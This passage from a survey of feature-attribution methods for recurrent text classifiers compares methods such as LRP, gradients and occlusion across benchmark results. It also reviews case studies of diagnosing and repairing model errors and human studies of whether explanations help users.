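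The paper argues that attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things. The length of a gradient measures sensitivity at one point, while KernelSHAP compares the text with a baseline, so there is no reason to expect their scores to agree. Disagreement is informative only if both methods measure the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same kind of altered input. The paper recommends first checking that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as whole words rather than parts of words. By this standard, many of the differences in earlier comparisons come from measuring different quantities and don't show that either score is wrong.

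Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction on tabular data. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs of models differed in at least one of their three most important features. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared training runs of speech classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The classifiers agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed poorly. The methods may be unreliable, or they may correctly describe networks that reach the same answer in different ways. Agreement between runs therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

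### Why the rankings change

The table brings together results for LSTMs. The columns show the correlation with the second number in subtraction, word deletion from correctly classified reviews, REAT's clause deletion, the newsgroup documents, verb agreement, retraining on the Treebank, and the planted ordered pair on the Treebank. The best value in the first column is −1, and higher is better in the others. A dash means the study gave no figure.

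| Method | Subtraction | Word deletion | Clause deletion | Hybrid documents | Verb agreement | Retraining | Planted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | – | 35 | 0.243 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 7.6 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | −0.988 | 66 | 0.199 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 28.0 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 0.253 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 37.8 | 0.83 |
| Occlusion (logit) | −0.690 | 96 | – | 0.60 | 0.86 | – | – |
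| LIME or its variant | – | – | 0.188 | 0.83 | 0.67 | – | 0.85 |
| LRP (signal-take-all) | −0.993 | 97 | – | 0.79 | 0.86 | – | – |
| CD | −0.500 | 92 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cell decomposition | – | – | – | 0.77 | 0.86 | – | – |
| REAT | – | – | 0.318 | – | – | – | – |
| Attention | – | – | – | – | – | 15.7 | – |

Much of the variation comes from how the evidence is spread in each task. Occlusion finds the subject of a verb because one noun usually decides the answer, and removing it changes the output. In a newsgroup post, many words indicate the same topic, so removing any one of them changes little and occlusion can't distinguish between them. The LIME variant works better on newsgroup posts than on finding subjects, because short passages are enough to recognise a topic but not to link a verb to a distant subject.

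The results also depend on what each test measures. Deletion checks whether a method ranks words by the effect of removing them, while subtraction checks whether it assigns the right amounts and signs. This is how CD can rank the words of a review well but get the amounts in subtraction wrong. CD also did best at separating phrases in Murdoch and colleagues' experiments, which measured the sentiment of a phrase by itself. Occlusion did best in the proxy test for translation, where a few words had to be enough to predict the next one.

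The tests also use different networks. Gradient times input was close to perfect on LSTMs with one hidden unit and a linear task, but fell well behind other methods on LSTMs with 60 or more units and saturated cells. Methods with the same name can also differ in whether they use the logit or the probability, and in whether they take the gradient's length or its signed product with the input.

LRP with signal-take-all was at or near the top in all four tests that included it. No other method in the table with as many results did as well. Neither Madsen and colleagues nor Bastings and colleagues tested it, however. REAT has even fewer results, but those for the same formula on GRUs suggest that it would usually do worse than LRP. Instead of relying on these averages, developers can train a copy of their own classifier on data with a planted rule that resembles the error they fear, and see which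 method finds the rule.

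## What attributions have done for researchers and end-users

Much of the evidence that attributions help researchers comes from case studies of individual errors.

### The "terribly charismatic" error

Du and colleagues used REAT, which scores each word by its share of the final hidden state, to examine a mistake by their LSTM for film reviews. The LSTM classified a test sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with a probability of 99.97%. REAT gave "terribly" the highest score for the negative class.

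They suspected that the LSTM treated "terribly" like "terrible" and hadn't learned that it can also mean "extremely". They plotted the REAT scores of both words over the dataset, and both words consistently counted against the positive class. This fits the suspicion, but the check relies on the same method as the original explanation.

Their next test used only the network's predictions. They replaced "terribly" with "extremely" or "very", and the prediction became positive. They then found test sentences containing "extremely" that the LSTM had classified as positive, and changed the word to "terribly". The last column of the table gives the margin between the two logits, calculated from the reported probabilities.

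| Sentence | Word | Prediction | Positive minus negative logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "talented and … charismatic" | terribly | negative, 99.97% | −8.1 |
| | extremely | positive, 81.29% | 1.5 |
| | very | positive, 99.53% | 5.4 |
| "it's also … effective" | extremely | positive, 99.74% | 5.9 |
| | terribly | negative, 99.00% | −4.6 |
| "… well acted" | extremely | positive, 99.98% | 8.5 |
| | terribly | negative, 87.70% | −2.0 |

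Exchanging "extremely" and "terribly" moves the margin by 9.6, 10.5 and 10.5. If the network used context to interpret "terribly", the word should have different effects in "terribly effective" and "terribly dull". Here it acts almost as if it had a fixed weight, as in a linear classifier, which supports the diagnosis. But the evidence is limited, since Du and colleagues show two of the reversed sentences and don't say how many others they tried. The margins for "extremely" and "very" also differ by 3.9 in the same sentence, so each swap partly measures the effect of the replacement word.

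Why the LSTM misread the word is less clear. Du and colleagues point to the embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context and which they froze during training on this dataset. They also note that "terribly" appears only a few times in the training data. Retraining with more examples such as "terribly funny", with the embeddings still frozen, could have shown whether the lack of examples was enough to explain the error.

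Their three classifiers were right on every training text but on fewer than 82% of the test texts, so they had clearly overfitted. Du and colleagues propose three repairs:

- checking the training data for imbalances and leaks,
- using embeddings that change with the context, such as those from ELMo or BERT,
- adding a term to the training objective that discourages the network from relying on superficial correlations.

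They tested none of them and left the work for later. The case therefore documents a convincing diagnosis, but no cure.

REAT scores can also describe a whole test set. Du and colleagues grouped the words by part of speech and compared their scores for each network's predicted class. In all three networks, superlative adverbs such as "most" had the highest median score and nouns had a median close to zero. Adjectives ranked fairly high. The LSTM and the GRU had similar patterns, but the bidirectional GRU differed from both. The scores suggest that the networks rely on the kinds of words that express opinions. This analysis would not have uncovered the problem with "terribly", because one misread adverb hardly affects the median of its group.

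### Negations that a network missed

Arras and colleagues used LRP with the signal-take-all rule to examine errors by their five-class sentiment classifier, a bidirectional LSTM. The model classified "it never fails to engage us" as negative. According to the heat map, it had not taken "never" into account.

Arras and colleagues wrote shorter variants to test the network. It classified "engages us" as positive and "never engages us" as negative, so it could use "never" in a simpler sentence. It also classified "fails to engage us" as negative. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed "never".

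A low score for "never" could not answer the question alone, because signal-take-all does not count a word's effect through a gate. The prediction was negative even with "never" in the sentence, which suggests at least that the word had too little effect to reverse "fails".

The network also classified "ecks this one off your must-see list" ("ecks" is a pun on "x") as very positive, because it failed to interpret the words before "must-see". When Arras and colleagues tried plainer negations, the network classified "neither a must-see film" as negative but still rated "never a must-see film" very positive. They suspect the network handles constructions from its training data better than others.

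In both examples, the heat map suggested where to look, and the new predictions confirmed the problem. Someone who already suspected the negations could have found the problem without attributions. Two examples are also too few to show how often attributions would save time. The network chose the correct class out of five for only 46.3% of the test sentences, so there were many other errors to explain.

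Arras and colleagues found it more helpful to explain the class that the network predicted than the correct class. This helps a researcher see why the network chose the wrong class. To see why it did not choose the correct class, the researcher would also need the scores for that class.

Arras and colleagues also used the scores to build a vector for each sentence, by multiplying each word's embedding by its score and adding up the results. Such vectors could help to find sentences with a similar sentiment. On a two-dimensional plot, the vectors weighted by LRP were more clearly ordered by sentiment than plain averages of the embeddings. However, they computed the scores for the correct class of each sentence, so the weighted vectors contained information about the label that the plain averages didn't have, and that a search tool wouldn't have for a new sentence.

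### Faults that nobody suspects

In these cases, researchers started from a prediction they knew was wrong. When a network makes a correct prediction for a bad reason, there is no error to alert them to the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such faults. They used non-recurrent image classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

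Researchers planted a misleading cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class it was planted in. They called the network "spurious" if this happened in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it happened in fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

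They then compared heat maps from four gradient methods with an ideal map that marks only the cue. The table shows the average similarity for images with the hospital tag, where 1 means the maps are identical. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals.

| Method | Hands, spurious | Hands, normal | Knees, spurious | Knees, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
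|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not. With plain gradients on the dog images, the normal network's map was even closer to the ideal map. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods did poorly at showing that a network relied on it.

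A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heat maps of spurious and normal networks on ordinary images. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue.

The lower figures alone don't prove this, because they mean the two networks' maps looked rather different. But a developer usually has only one network and no normal one to compare it with. Even a visible difference would not identify the tag, because the tag is not in the image.

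*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

Adebayo and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to other kinds of data, but one part very probably applies to recurrent text classifiers. An attribution scores only the words in the text it explains, so it can't show that a classifier depends on a word the text doesn't contain. Finding out whether the false alarms are rarer or more common in text would need a separate test.

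For text, Adebayo and colleagues refer to the planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues, some of which were used with bidirectional LSTMs. The researchers knew which tokens to look for and explained texts that contained them. Similarly, in the "terribly" case, the sentence contained the misleading word and the researchers explained the class it favoured. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions under these conditions, to confirm that a network relies on a visible cue. A text classifier could also rely on a review's length or general style. Like the blurred background, such a cue would be harder to find, because it isn't located in any single word.

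### Letting people switch off features

Researchers can look for unsuspected cues by collecting attributions over the whole training set and asking people what looks wrong. Earlier repair methods worked on single predictions. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people LIME explanations for a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. People marked irrelevant words, and the researchers removed these from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this for three rounds.

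In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) warn that corrections to single predictions can make a classifier worse overall. They asked people to judge the network's internal features instead. Their main experiments used convolutional networks, not recurrent ones, with 30 features feeding the output layer. Each feature responds to two, three or four consecutive words.

For every training text, they used LRP to find the words that had activated each feature, and displayed the results as a word cloud. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk said which class the words suggested, with ten answers per question. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the researchers disabled it. With $f$ for the vector of features and $U$ for the output weights, the repaired network computes

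$$p = \text{softmax}\big((U \odot Q) f + b\big)$$

where $Q$ contains a column of zeros for each disabled feature and ones elsewhere. They then retrained only the output layer.

Disabling features helped most where the training data contained obvious accidental patterns. A network trained to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had used people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", as signs of atheism. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of its 30 features. The macro F1 score (the average over the classes) then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist websites.

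The gain was much smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews. One of its features responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which often appear in favourable reviews. After six features were removed based on the workers' answers, the score on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One decided from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the other detected abusive messages. They measured how much the rate of false positives (FPR) differed for texts that mention men or women:

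$$\text{FPED} = \lvert \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{male}} \rvert + \lvert \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{female}} \rvert$$

FNED is the same measure for false negatives. Lower values of both mean less bias.

| Network | Biographies: FPED | FNED | Macro F1 | Abuse: FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Repaired by crowd workers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
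| Repaired by one strict annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd workers reduced the bias for biographies but increased it for abusive messages, although their instructions were not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. They kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", because the phrases were abusive. With other features gone, the retrained output layer may have depended more on the ones they kept. A single annotator who disabled every feature involving gender words reduced the bias, but the model lost some accuracy.

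People can therefore understand an explanation and still make the wrong repair. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also compare these repaired networks only with the originals, not with networks that lost the same number of features at random, so some of the improvement could come from having fewer features rather than from the workers' judgement.

The researchers compared different groups of features in a smaller experiment, which included bidirectional LSTMs. Workers rated the features of classifiers trained on only 500 Yelp reviews, and the researchers divided the features into the best, middle and worst ten. If the ratings reflect what the features do, disabling the best ten should reduce performance the most.

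| Macro F1 on Yelp | Convolutional network | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.732 | 0.799 |
| Without the ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.798 |
| Without the middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Without the ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.793 |

The convolutional network behaved as expected and improved slightly without its worst features. In the LSTM, the features that workers rated highest mattered least. On a second task, sorting product reviews into four categories, the LSTM's results were in the expected order, but the gap between the best and the middle features was only 0.005, less than the variation between runs.

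The LSTM's features are harder to display than convolutional ones. A convolutional feature depends on a few adjacent words, so its word cloud can show exactly what activated it. A recurrent feature can depend on all the words up to that point, and it can be positive or negative. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore made two word clouds for each LSTM feature, one from the three highest-scoring words in every text and one from the three lowest-scoring. They suspect these clouds didn't represent the features accurately, and describe understanding recurrent features as an open problem.

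Redundancy may also have weakened the result. The LSTM on Yelp lost no more than 0.036 even without 20 of its 30 features. The successful repairs are therefore evidence about convolutional networks, and can't be assumed to work on recurrent ones.

### Guessing what the classifier predicted

Treviso and Martins used human readers to test explanations of a recurrent network, an LSTM with attention that classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. For 200 reviews, two annotators saw only the words that an explanation method had selected, in random order, and guessed the sentiment. The experiment measured how often their guesses matched the classifier's prediction and how often they matched the correct label.

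A high match with the classifier can be misleading, because the classifier is usually right. Readers who recognise the sentiment of a review will agree with it most of the time without learning anything about how it works. Its errors are more informative. If the classifier is right, a guess matches either both the prediction and the correct label or neither. If it is wrong, then with two classes the guess must match exactly one of them. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate and $q$ the share of its errors on which readers guess what it predicted. Then

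$$\text{match with prediction} - \text{match with label} = e \, (2q - 1)$$

The classifier was wrong on about 8% of the whole test set. If its error rate was the same on the 200 reviews, the published results give the estimates in the last column. These estimates are rough because they rest on only about 16 misclassified reviews.

| Words selected by | Average number of words | Match with prediction (%) | Match with correct label (%) | Estimated match when the classifier was wrong (%) |
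|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 53 |
| Attention | 5 | 89.25 | 88.25 | 56 |
| Erasure | 5 | 89.25 | 86.25 | 69 |
| Trained explainer | 2.7 | 96.75 | 89.25 | 97 |

Erasure here means replacing the vector of the word with the most attention with zeros, running the network again, and repeating this until five words are found. On the classifier's errors, words chosen by attention or gradients seem to have helped readers little more than random guessing would. The gradient scores were absolute values, so the five words could include some that counted against the prediction.

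The trained explainer did far better with fewer words. Treviso and Martins had trained it to communicate the classifier's prediction to a model standing in for a layperson, and its words apparently conveyed wrong predictions as clearly as correct ones. Such words help someone who wants to know what the classifier decided, which the user can already see in most applications, but they don't warn of an error.

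On another task, readers saw a few selected words from one sentence and the whole of a second, and judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With words chosen by the trained explainer, a machine recovered the classifier's prediction in 93.5% of cases, but people did so in only 58%. The precautions against a private code between explainer and machine were apparently not enough here. People did better with words chosen by attention (72%) or erasure (72.5%).

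Even these higher figures are hard to interpret. A machine given only the second sentence, with no selected words, matched about 74% of the predictions. The human experiment had no group that saw only the second sentence and none that saw random words, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped people.

Longer explanations were not necessarily better. When a machine did the guessing, its success first rose with the number of words and then fell, because a long list conveys more about the text and less about what the classifier used. Readers of film reviews matched the older rationalizer's prediction in 79% of cases from an average of 39 words. That figure is for a different classifier, so it can't be compared directly with those in the table.

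Tests without people are much cheaper than tests with people, but can only partly replace them. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had crowd workers guess a classifier's output from texts with the most relevant words highlighted. The workers' results correlated only moderately with those of tests that delete words, and other factors also influenced the workers' judgements. So a method that does well in a deletion test on an LSTM may still be of little help to the model's users.

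### More trust or better-placed trust

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a classifier. About half of their 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw predictions from a network that recognised dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the networks were normal, and others relied on a planted cue.

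One group received a smoothed gradient map with the predictions. Another received scores for named concepts, computed with TCAV, and a third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed: normal network | Uninformed: spurious network | Informed: normal network | Informed: spurious network |
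|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Smoothed gradient | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations can lower people's trust in both normal and spurious networks without helping them tell the two apart. This happened among uninformed participants who saw influential training images. Their median rating was 3 for both kinds of network, a point lower than in the control group.

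The gradient maps and concept scores helped more. Uninformed participants who saw them rated the normal network 4 and the spurious one 3, while the control group rated both 4. Their trust was therefore somewhat better placed than the control group's, but a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop anyone from using the network. Only informed participants who saw concept scores rated the spurious network below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led uninformed participants to clearly reject the spurious network.

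Simpler kinds of help can serve end-users at least as well as attributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study on image tasks in which attributions helped people no more than similar images from the training data did. A text classifier could likewise show a few labeled training reviews that resemble the new one.

These studies used images, so their figures don't transfer to recurrent networks. Highlighted words may be easier to interpret than highlighted pixels, since readers need no technical knowledge to find it odd that "Keith" is marked as evidence of atheism. But they have to come across a text containing that name, and a misleading cue can also look sensible. Few people would object to a sentiment classifier that highlights "terrible", even if it treats "terribly" the same way.

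The ratings also apply to a whole network, while a doctor or a loan applicant has to judge a single prediction. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Treviso and Martins measured whether seeing an explanation made people more likely to accept individual wrong predictions.
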